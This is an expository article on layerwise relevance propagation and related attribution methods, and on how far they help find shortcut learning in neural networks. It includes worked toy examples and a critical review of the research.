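# Layerwise relevance propagation and other attribution methods as tools for finding errors in neural networks

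## Why an accurate model can be wrong, and what attribution is meant to show

Attribution methods are used to find which parts of an input mattered to a particular output of a neural network. Anyone who builds, checks or uses a model can apply them after training, without changing the network. If a network classifies a photograph as a ship, an attribution method gives each pixel a score for its part in that classification. For a sentence, it scores each word. Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, is one of the best-known methods. Its developers have used it to show that accurate models sometimes depend on incidental features of their data, such as lettering in the corner of a picture. This suggests that attribution methods might help people find errors that ordinary testing misses, and then correct them so that the model works better on new data. How much the methods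 help with this is less settled than their popularity suggests.

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers of units called neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute a neuron's activation $a_j$, the computer multiplies each activation $a_i$ in the layer below by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds the products and a constant $b_j$, and applies a fixed function $\rho$ to the total, so that $a_j = \rho(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j)$. In many networks, $\rho$ simply turns negative totals into zero. The lowest layer is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The top layer holds one score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the answers mostly agree with the labels. Nobody writes down what a ship, for example, looks like, and the rule the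 network learns is spread over a great many weights, so no one can simply read it off.

### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Developers normally split their dataset at random, train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a regularity peculiar to the dataset, because a random split puts that regularity in both parts.

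Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network classified new pictures very well when the shapes were in the same positions. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the original pictures, namely classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended one.

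Position in these pictures is a spurious cue, an input feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but doesn't belong to the task. A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on such a cue. Which features belong to the task is a human judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues concede; the star-and-moon data alone don't determine which rule is right. To expose a shortcut, a tester needs shifted data, which is new data where the cue is missing or no longer correlates with the label.

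Sometimes shifted data appear only when a model is used somewhere new. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from others. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a distinctive metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. A tester can also create shifted data deliberately. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), an investigation of clinical speech recordings, cites an experiment in which researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before.

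An invented example shows how misleading accuracy on held-out data can be. Suppose a held-out set contains 1,000 photographs of ferries and 1,000 of cargo ships. One picture agency, which prints its name in a corner of each photograph, supplied 95 percent of the ferry photographs and 5 percent of the cargo ship photographs. A model that labels a photograph "ferry" when the agency's name appears and "cargo ship" when it doesn't is right 95 percent of the time. A second model uses the shape of the hull and is right 94 percent of the time, whether or not the name appears, so it scores lower than the model that ignores the ships.

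| Photographs | Number | Correct, tag model | Correct, hull model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry with tag | 950 | 950 (100%) | 893 (94%) |
| Ferry without tag | 50 | 0 (0%) | 47 (94%) |
| Cargo ship with tag | 50 | 0 (0%) | 47 (94%) |
| Cargo ship without tag | 950 | 950 (100%) | 893 (94%) |
| All held-out photographs | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,880 (94%) |
| Shifted data, half of each class with tag | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 1,880 (94%) |

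A developer who chooses the model with the higher average accuracy will keep the tag model, which is the wrong one. The held-out set contains the evidence against it, in the 100 photographs where tag and class disagree, but the developer will see a pattern in those errors only if they think to sort the photographs by tag. They can then compute worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst. This is 0 percent for the tag model and 94 percent for the hull model.

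Real networks are rarely as bad as the tag model, but they can still be much less accurate on some groups of inputs than on average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95 percent of waterbirds in the training data appeared over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on test pictures, but 60.0 percent on the worst combination of bird and background. The researchers had balanced the backgrounds in the test set to get enough pictures of the rare groups, then weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, so the average is roughly what a developer would have seen with a test set as skewed as the training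 data. On a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender, average accuracy was 94.8 percent and worst-group accuracy 41.1 percent. On pairs of sentences, where words such as "never" tended to go with the label "contradiction", the figures were 82.5 and 65.7 percent.

The same networks were at least 99.9 percent accurate on the training examples, even in their worst groups, so counting training errors would not have revealed the problem. They had fitted the few exceptions individually, without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

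Newer systems have the same problem. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that can call outside tools. In its training, factual questions came with a particular formatting tag and usually required a web search, while mathematical questions required running code. When the researchers added the tag to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool.

However, worst-group accuracy can be measured only after someone has named the cue and labeled the examples by it. Sagawa and colleagues could do this because they had chosen cues they already knew about. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that such labels are rarely available in practice, and that the data that developers use to choose between models often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data.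 Operators most need help when the cue is unknown, and this is the case for which people recommend attribution methods.

### Clever Hans

The LRP literature calls a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right 90 to 100 percent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 percent of the time when the questioner did not. When the horse wore large blinders, it was right in 89 percent of the trials in which it could see the questioner and 6 percent of those in which it could not. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number.

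The name "Clever Hans" entered machine learning through more than one line of research. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, used "horse" for any system that appears to solve a problem when it does not, a usage he traced to his own work of 2014. He studied software that classifies recordings by musical style, a field where researchers had long treated agreement with a dataset's labels as evidence of musical knowledge. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to image classifiers, including one that relied on a printed tag to recognise photographs of horses. Other researchers study much the same problem as dataset bias, simplicity bias or distributional robustness, and Delzer and Bender complain that each group mostly cites its own work.

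Pfungst's procedure had two parts. The blinders showed that the horse depended on something it saw, but not what that was. Pfungst found the head movement only by watching the horse's owner closely during the taps. Testing a model on shifted data can likewise show that it depends on some cue, provided that the tester has some idea of what to block. Attribution methods are supposed to help identify the cue.

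### Scores for one decision

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a score for each input feature. The scores can be drawn as colours over the input to form a heatmap. The methods compute the scores differently (LRP passes the output score back through the layers), but their heatmaps look similar, with bright patches where the method assigns importance. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this as a reduced form of explanation. A comprehensive one would follow the whole causal chain from input to output, which they considered out of reach in 2019. A bright patch over a ferry's bow shows where the method assigns importance, but not whether the curve of the bow, its colour or the spray in front of it made the difference.

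An attribution is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that its scores match what changes the model's output. The obvious check is to remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, warns that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in output when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the drop when only they remain. Suppose that either the tag or the hull in a ferry image is enough for the model to give a high ferry score, and that a heatmap marks only the tag. Deleting the tag barely changes the output, so the heatmap does badly on comprehensiveness, but keeping only the tag also barely changes it, so the heatmap does well on sufficiency. Another measure is whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between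 the model's output on this input and its output on a reference input. Passing this test is poor evidence for a method whose formula guarantees that total.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The same applies to debugging, where a heatmap that covers the hull of a ferry will reassure an operator whether or not the model used the hull.

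Another problem is that attribution methods explain individual decisions, while a search for shortcuts requires knowledge of a network's general patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these local and global interpretability, and suggest that the global kind may matter more for detecting bias. The two nearly coincide in a linear model, where each feature has the same weight for every input, but they differ in a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the wheelhouse was a good indicator for some photographs of ships, and the sails or the bow for others. When they averaged the heatmaps over all the ships, the centre of the image stood out, which was accurate but uninformative.

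So one heatmap with a bright tag shows, at best, that the tag mattered for one ferry. To find out whether the model has a shortcut, an operator has to check for a pattern across thousands of ferries, either by looking at many heatmaps, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call laborious and costly, or by sorting the heatmaps automatically.

### Four separate claims

Papers and advocates often speak of attribution methods as "finding errors" in models. At least four claims are bundled together in that phrase:

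- The heatmap reflects the model, in the sense that its scores are faithful.
- The heatmap reveals a fault that nobody suspected.
- A person who reads the heatmap notices the fault.
- Acting on the heatmap improves the model's results on shifted data.

None of these guarantees the others. A faithful heatmap may mark an agency's tag that the operator already knew about. It may mark an unknown tag on one photograph among thousands that nobody opens, or a reader may mistake the bright corner for part of the quay. An operator who spots the tag, crops it out and retrains may end up with a model that depends on the harbour in the background. Some benchmarks account for this last problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which uses worst-group accuracy to compare models that handle both images and text, includes a test called UrbanCars in which the type of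 car is correlated with both the background and the objects nearby. To score well, a model has to classify the cars without relying on either cue.

Networks can also improve without heatmaps. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to minimise the error on its worst group, and stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group of bird pictures rose to 86.0 percent. This required group labels but no attribution scores. An improvement after an operator uses a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap helped, unless the result is compared with what the operator could have done without it.

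Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an explanation should be evaluated according to the claim made for it. They rank three kinds of evaluation by closeness to real use. The closest has experts do their real task, the next has lay people do a simplified task, and the last uses formal measures without people. They think formal measures are most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated. For attribution, mathematical results and tests that alter the input provide evidence about faithfulness. Audits of trained models, analyses of known failures and experiments with planted faults help show whether heatmaps reveal errors, and studies with people help show whether readers notice them. Attempts to repair a model, tested on shifted data, help show whether the model improves.

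Researchers have not given these equal attention. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts for work on explainable AI, the wider field that includes attribution methods, and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7 percent of all the papers) included one. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss user studies not mentioned in the abstract, and an earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, put it at one in five. In many of the 128, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, and a participant can answer yes without having found any fault in the model.

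## How layerwise relevance propagation divides up a model's output

LRP takes a model's score for one class and divides it among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, until it is distributed over the input features. This takes one ordinary run of the network and one pass back through it. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, put its speed at hundreds of heatmaps a second on a graphics processor, which matters to an operator looking for patterns across thousands of images. The arithmetic for a small network is easy to do by hand, and doing it shows how much the relevance scores depend on which version of LRP the operator picked, which is hard to see in a finished heatmap.

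### One pass forward, one pass back

Suppose a tiny network scores photographs for the class "horse". Its input $x_1$ is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a horse, and $x_2$ is 1 if a photographer's tag appears in the corner. Two neurons sit between the inputs and the output. Both turn negative totals into zero, a function known as ReLU, and all the constants $b_j$ (the biases) are zero:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + 2h_2$$

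The tag is a spurious cue, and $h_1$ responds mainly to it. For a photograph with both a horse and a tag, $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 1$ and the output is 6. The computer keeps all the activations from this forward pass because the backward pass requires them.

A real classifier has one output per class, so the operator then chooses which one to explain. Samek and colleagues normally start from the logit (the raw score, before conversion to a probability) of the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, they suggest starting from the correct class, to see what evidence contributed to its score. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, uses a photograph of a castle, for which the image classifier VGG-16 gives "castle" a score of 11.0, "church" 9.5 and "monastery" 9.4. LRP applied to the castle score highlights evidence for a castle. Old stone walls presumably count towards all three classes, so they could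 be bright on the heatmap without explaining why "castle" scored higher than "church".

The backward pass starts by setting the relevance of the chosen output to its score, here 6. Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the amount that neuron $i$ contributes to the total of neuron $j$ in the layer above. The basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, is

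$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Neuron $j$ splits its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to how much each contributed to $j$'s total input, and neuron $i$'s relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from every neuron above it.

In the example, the output of 6 consists of 4 from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$ (an activation of 1 times a weight of 2), so $h_1$ has a relevance of 4 and $h_2$ has a relevance of 2. The horse shape contributes 1 to $h_1$ and the tag contributes 3, so $h_1$ passes 1 to the horse shape and 3 to the tag. The horse shape contributes 2 to $h_2$ and the tag contributes −1, for a total of 1, so their shares are $2/1$ and $-1/1$. Multiplying these by its relevance of 2, $h_2$ passes 4 to the horse shape and −2 to the tag. The horse shape's total score is therefore 5 and the tag's is 1.

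The scores in each layer add up to 6 (6, then 4 + 2, then 5 + 1). This property, called conservation, follows from the rule because the shares of relevance that a neuron passes on add up to one. With biases, conservation holds only approximately. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron with bias $b_j$ and total $z_j$ (including the bias) passes on a fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of its relevance, and the bias absorbs the rest.

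Bach and colleagues were explicit that conservation doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and gave an example of a bad formula that satisfies them. It divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to $h_2$, this formula would give the horse shape 1.33 and the tag 0.67. These add up to 2 as they should, but the tag would appear to have supported $h_2$ when it actually lowered $h_2$.

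### The choice of rule

The basic rule can behave badly when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If $x_2$ were 1.9, the total of $h_2$ would be 0.1, and the shares would be 20 and −19 times whatever relevance $h_2$ had. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs some relevance, mostly from neurons whose contributions are weak or contradict each other. Samek and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes noise from the heatmap. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which is very large compared with the values in this example, $h_1$ passes on four fifths of its relevance and $h_2$ only half. The horse shape receives 2.4 and the tag 1.2, so the constant has absorbed the remaining 2.4 of the original 6.

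The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ is $w$ if $w$ is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, positive weights double. This doesn't change how $h_1$ divides its relevance, because both of its weights are positive, but the contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1, which total 3. The scores are then 3.67 for the horse shape and 2.33 for the tag.

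The alpha-beta rule splits the positive and negative contributions separately and then combines the results:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Bach and colleagues write a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which is the same rule with the sign of $\beta$ reversed. The most common setting is $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, which ignores negative contributions. Under this positive-only rule, all of $h_2$'s relevance goes to the horse shape, and the final scores are 3 and 3. As $\gamma$ grows, the gamma rule approaches the same result.

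The input layer often needs its own rule. The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that the activations below are never negative, which is true of the outputs of ReLU neurons but not of pixel values after the usual rescaling. One rule for pixels uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $u_i$. It replaces $z_{ij}$ in the basic rule with $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-$, which measures each contribution against the least favourable value the pixel could have had. Montavon applies it to handwritten digits, with black background coded as −1 and white ink as +1. The heatmap for a "3" marks two bars of empty background beside the digit, where ink would probably have turned it into an "8". For inputs without fixed limits, another rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. A "flat" rule spreads relevance evenly over all of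 a neuron's inputs to blur the heatmap.

| Rule | Horse shape | Tag | Sum | Tag relative to horse shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Epsilon ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| Gamma ($\gamma = 1$) | 3.67 | 2.33 | 6 | 0.64 |
| Positive-only ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Squared weights at the input, basic above | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.00 |

Every row uses the same network, photograph and output. Bach and colleagues divide each score by the largest one before colouring their heatmaps. On a heatmap coloured this way, the tag would be faint under the basic rule, as bright as the horse under the positive-only rule, and brighter than the horse under the squared-weight rule. Someone checking for shortcuts could reasonably dismiss the tag under one rule and flag it under another.

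It's not obvious which row is right, even for a network this small. Removing the tag from the photograph lowers the output from 6 to 5, so the tag seems to be worth 1, the value the basic rule assigns to it. But a photograph with a tag and no horse scores 3, the value the positive-only rule assigns to the tag. (This exact agreement doesn't hold in general.) The second fact seems more important for debugging, because the tag alone produces half the score of a tagged horse. An operator who relied on the basic rule would probably underestimate the problem.

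### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems with this. In a ReLU network, applying the basic rule everywhere gives the same scores as multiplying each input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that input. (Near the example photograph the output equals $5x_1 + x_2$, which gives 5 and 1 directly.) In deep networks, the gradient changes erratically between nearby inputs (gradient shattering), which makes the heatmap speckled. The positive-only rule produces clean heatmaps, but they barely depend on the class. In a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, it marked much the same areas whether the researchers used it to explain the output for the dog or for the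 cat.

The usual remedy is to use different rules in different layers. Image classifiers such as VGG-16 begin with convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and end with fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. Montavon's recipe for VGG-16 uses the basic rule in the layers nearest the output, the epsilon rule in the middle layers, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower layers, and a separate rule for the pixels. Samek and colleagues explain that the top few layers compute a fairly simple function, so the basic rule is safe there and keeps the classes apart. Lower down, the many nonlinear layers above make the effect of a single pixel hard to determine, and favouring positive contributions in effect scores groups of neighbouring pixels together. Practitioners follow this kind of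 advice. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

The case for mixing rules rested on how the heatmaps looked until Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it. They measured the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside boxes people had drawn around the objects in two collections of photographs. Mixing rules put a larger fraction inside the boxes than using a single rule did, and it distinguished better between classes.

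This is evidence that mixed rules work better only if the models rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background, filling each pixel with the dataset's average colour at that position. Covering the object lowered the models' scores more than covering the background did. This reasonably supports the assumption on average over thousands of images, but finding errors depends on the exceptions. If a network recognises horses by a tag, a faithful heatmap should put its relevance outside the box, and it would score worse on this measure. Choosing rules because they highlight objects may therefore make shortcuts harder to see.

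A heatmap can also highlight the right object for the wrong reason. Samek and colleagues applied LRP to a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured blocks and balls. They used the positive-only rule for the image because it had done best in earlier tests against known target objects. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a network of the same design and compared 1,000 of its heatmaps. When they changed the question, the heatmap highlighted other objects. When they kept the question and used LRP to explain a wrong answer, the heatmap looked the same as for the right one. The question had influenced the features in the convolutional layers, which was enough to put the relevance in the right place, but the final layers, which produce the answer, had almost no effect on the heatmap. If someone retrained those layers to answer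 "sphere" where they had answered "cube", the heatmap wouldn't show the change. There is also a proof that the positive-only rule tends to produce heatmaps that are insensitive to the final layers.

There may be no established choice of rules for a new kind of network. Samek and colleagues suggest trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer by default, or searching over rules and settings if the operator can measure the quality of explanations objectively. Sixt and Landgraf quote LRP's developers as advising users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him", which tests whether an explanation is plausible to a person rather than whether it is faithful to the network.

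### Deep Taylor decomposition

The developers have a theory that is supposed to make the choice of rule less arbitrary. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) builds on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function $f$ near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ by a linear formula:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

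A reference point where the function is zero is called a root point. With a root point, the formula divides all of $f(x)$ into one term per feature. Roughly, the root point is a version of the input without the evidence, and each feature gets credit for the difference it makes.

A Taylor expansion works poorly when applied to a whole deep network at once. Bach and colleagues note that the nearest root point may look identical to the original image, in which case the differences between them mean nothing to a person. Shattered gradients also add noise. Deep Taylor decomposition instead applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, so the function is just a ReLU and its root points are easy to find. To do this, it treats each neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a constant.

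In the example this assumption is exactly true, with a constant of 1 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$. The total of $h_2$ is zero wherever $x_2 = 2x_1$, so every point on that line is a root point. The point $(0, 0)$, with neither horse nor tag, gives the horse shape 4 and the tag −2, as the basic rule does. The point $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ gives the shares of the gamma rule, and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$, which keeps the tag and removes half the horse, gives those of the positive-only rule. Each rule therefore corresponds to a different version of the photograph without the evidence that $h_2$ responds to. The epsilon rule corresponds to a point short of the root, where the neuron is still partly active, and the relevance lost under this rule equals the neuron's remaining relevance at that point.

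Samek and colleagues argue that, seen this way, the rules are more than heuristics. A developer can check whether a rule's reference point is close to the actual input and whether it is a valid input. The basic rule does badly on the first test because its reference point is the origin, which is far from most real data.

These considerations narrow the choice of root points but don't settle it, even in the example network, where every assumption of the theory holds exactly. If we require only that the root points have values between 0 and 1, $h_1$ has one root point, $(0, 0)$, but $h_2$ has a line segment of them, and by moving along it we can give the tag any total score from 1 to 3. Without that requirement, we can give the tag any score.

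Sixt and Landgraf prove more general results for deep ReLU networks. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is a linear function within each. If the root points stay constant for small changes in the input, the layer-by-layer calculation reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point, which is close to the simple method it was meant to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, the result also depends on how they vary, and a suitable choice of that variation can produce any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify anything is "clearly insufficient".

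Sixt and Landgraf also found that the standard rules violate the theory's conditions. A root point has to lie in the same linear region as the input, because otherwise the expansion uses the wrong gradient. They built a random network with three layers of ten neurons and calculated the root points for 1,000 inputs. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7 percent of the root points had the same gradient as the input, when all of them should have. For 13.9 percent of the root points, the network's output was exactly the same as for the input, so the difference between the root point and the input can't explain the output. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but not to estimate how often this happens in trained models. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

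The developers' argument for the lower layers was always approximate. Samek and colleagues argue that a neuron's supposed constant should change slowly, because it depends on the activations only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. This is plausible, but they give no limit on the error. I think the theory has proved useful for inventing rules, including the pixel rule, and for seeing what each rule assumes, but it does not justify trusting the resulting heatmap.

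### Concept relevance propagation

Even with a fixed rule, a single heatmap hides how individual neurons use an input, because it adds up the relevance that reaches the input through all of them. In the example, the basic rule gives the tag a score of 1, which is the sum of 3 through $h_1$ and −2 through $h_2$. An operator who sees only the total can't tell that one neuron depends heavily on the tag.

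Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate these routes. At a layer of the operator's choice, their method keeps the relevance of selected neurons, sets the relevance of the others to zero, and continues the backward pass as usual. The share that neuron $j$ passes to neuron $i$ becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j$$

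where $m_j$ is 1 for a selected neuron and 0 for any other. Selecting only $h_1$ gives the horse shape 1 and the tag 3. Selecting only $h_2$ gives 4 and −2. The two results add up to the ordinary scores of 5 and 1, and the first makes the shortcut easy to see.

In a convolutional network, the natural unit to select is a channel, the set of neurons that apply one filter across the image. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel stands for one concept, such as fur or an eye. They rank a layer's channels by relevance to the decision and draw a separate heatmap for each of the top ones.

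This shows where a channel detected something, but not what it detected. To work that out, Achtibat and colleagues collect other images in which the channel has the most relevance to a particular class, a procedure they call relevance maximisation. The older approach is to collect the images that activate the channel most strongly, but a strongly active channel may have little influence on the output. In one of their cases, several channels were all active on buttons and keys, so activations alone would have suggested that the channels were redundant. But for the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, while for "laptop" it was the other way round.

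The researchers also used the method to study a watermark in a photograph of a safe, which VGG-16 had classified correctly. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the band across the middle where the watermark ran. The most relevant channels in that band responded to the white strokes of written characters. The researchers switched off 20 of these channels one after another and concluded that the watermark had helped the model but had not been decisive. They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, had high relevance, and found whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Photographs in these classes often had similar watermarks, some so faint that a person could easily miss them.

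I think this is an advance on the single heatmap for finding errors, because the operator started with one suspicious picture and found other affected classes without labelling any watermarks. Someone still had to be suspicious of the first picture. Channel 361 also responded to puma whiskers and spiderweb threads, so the assumption of one concept per channel failed in the case where the method was most useful. Deleting the channel might remove a shortcut for safes but also damage the recognition of pumas, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest limiting corrections to particular classes. They also acknowledge that the concept names are their own interpretations of the example images.

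The method's results also depend on the choice of rule. Under the positive-only rule, selecting $h_2$ assigns a relevance of 2 to the horse shape and 0 to the tag, which hides the tag's negative effect on that neuron.

### Applying LRP to any architecture

Because LRP works through the internal structure of a network, each new kind of layer has needed a new rule. There is some disagreement even about established layers such as max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Samek and colleagues say that the largest activation can receive all the relevance, while Montavon treats the layer as if it had taken an average.

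Relevance is harder to divide in layers that multiply activations together. LSTMs, an older kind of network for text and other sequences, multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, or splitting it in proportion to their values. All three rules satisfy conservation, so researchers can't use it to choose between them. Samek and colleagues report that giving everything to the signal worked best in experiments on standard LSTMs, but that other rules can do better on modified ones. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, required further rules for their attention layers. The existing software for applying these rules needs a specially modified copy of each model.

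Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to end this cycle with a system called DynamicLRP. They attach rules to elementary operations on arrays of numbers, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than to whole layers, because new architectures mostly combine the same operations in new ways. As a network runs, the widely used programming library PyTorch records its operations in a graph so that it can calculate gradients later. DynamicLRP follows this graph backwards and applies a relevance rule at each step.

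The main difficulty is that the graph stores only what the gradients require. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both numbers, whatever they are, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore creates what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It postpones the division and continues through the graph until it reaches an operation with stored values, then recalculates the missing numbers from those values and completes the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time grows no faster than that of an ordinary forward and backward pass, although the promises take up extra memory.

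DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the graphs of 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, speech recognisers and Mamba, a sequence model that is not a transformer. Lee and Millan Arias also tested faithfulness by blurring parts of images, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measuring the gap between the two effects on the output. On VGG-16 the gap was 1.77, against 1.69 for an established LRP library. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP tied with a specialised version of LRP at 1.46, while three gradient-based methods reached 0.10 at most. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images a second against the specialised version's 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory against 0.96.

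Lee and Millan Arias also tested two language models that answer questions by marking a passage of text. The word with the highest relevance lay inside the model's answer 97.5 percent of the time for one model and 98.6 percent for the other. This is a fairly weak test for finding errors, because one would expect the words a model selects to matter to its selection. The result also doesn't show whether the model found those words by understanding the question or by some shortcut.

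More generally, software that covers an operation has a rule for it, but the rule may not be a good one. Lee and Millan Arias write that their system preserves LRP's theoretical guarantees, but Sixt and Landgraf's results leave little of these apart from conservation. Lee and Millan Arias's proposed rule for addition shows how little conservation guarantees. It divides relevance between $a$ and $b$ in proportion to their absolute sizes. If a program calculated $2x_1$ and $-x_2$ separately and then added them to get $h_2$, this rule would give the tag 0.67, where the basic rule gives it −2. Bach and colleagues had given the same formula in 2015 as an example of a division that conserves relevance but misrepresents the model.

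## Other attribution methods and how their answers differ

LRP needs a rule for every operation in a network. Most other attribution methods are easier to run because they need much less. Some use only gradients, which standard software already computes for training, and others alter the input and record how the output changes. These methods measure different things and can give quite different scores for the same photograph.

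The small horse-and-tag network is useful for comparing attribution methods because four outputs describe its behaviour on whole photographs. The output is 0 with neither a horse nor a tag, 5 with only a horse, 3 with only a tag, and 6 with both. The tag therefore adds 3 to the output for an empty picture but only 1 for a picture of a horse, where it also suppresses $h_2$. Any method that gives the tag a single score has to account for this difference in some way.

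In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the chosen class on input $x$, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$.

### Methods based on the slope

The plain gradient, often called a saliency map, is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if feature $i$ changed slightly. Computing it requires access to the weights and one backward pass. For the photograph with both horse and tag, the gradient is 5 for the horse shape and 1 for the tag.

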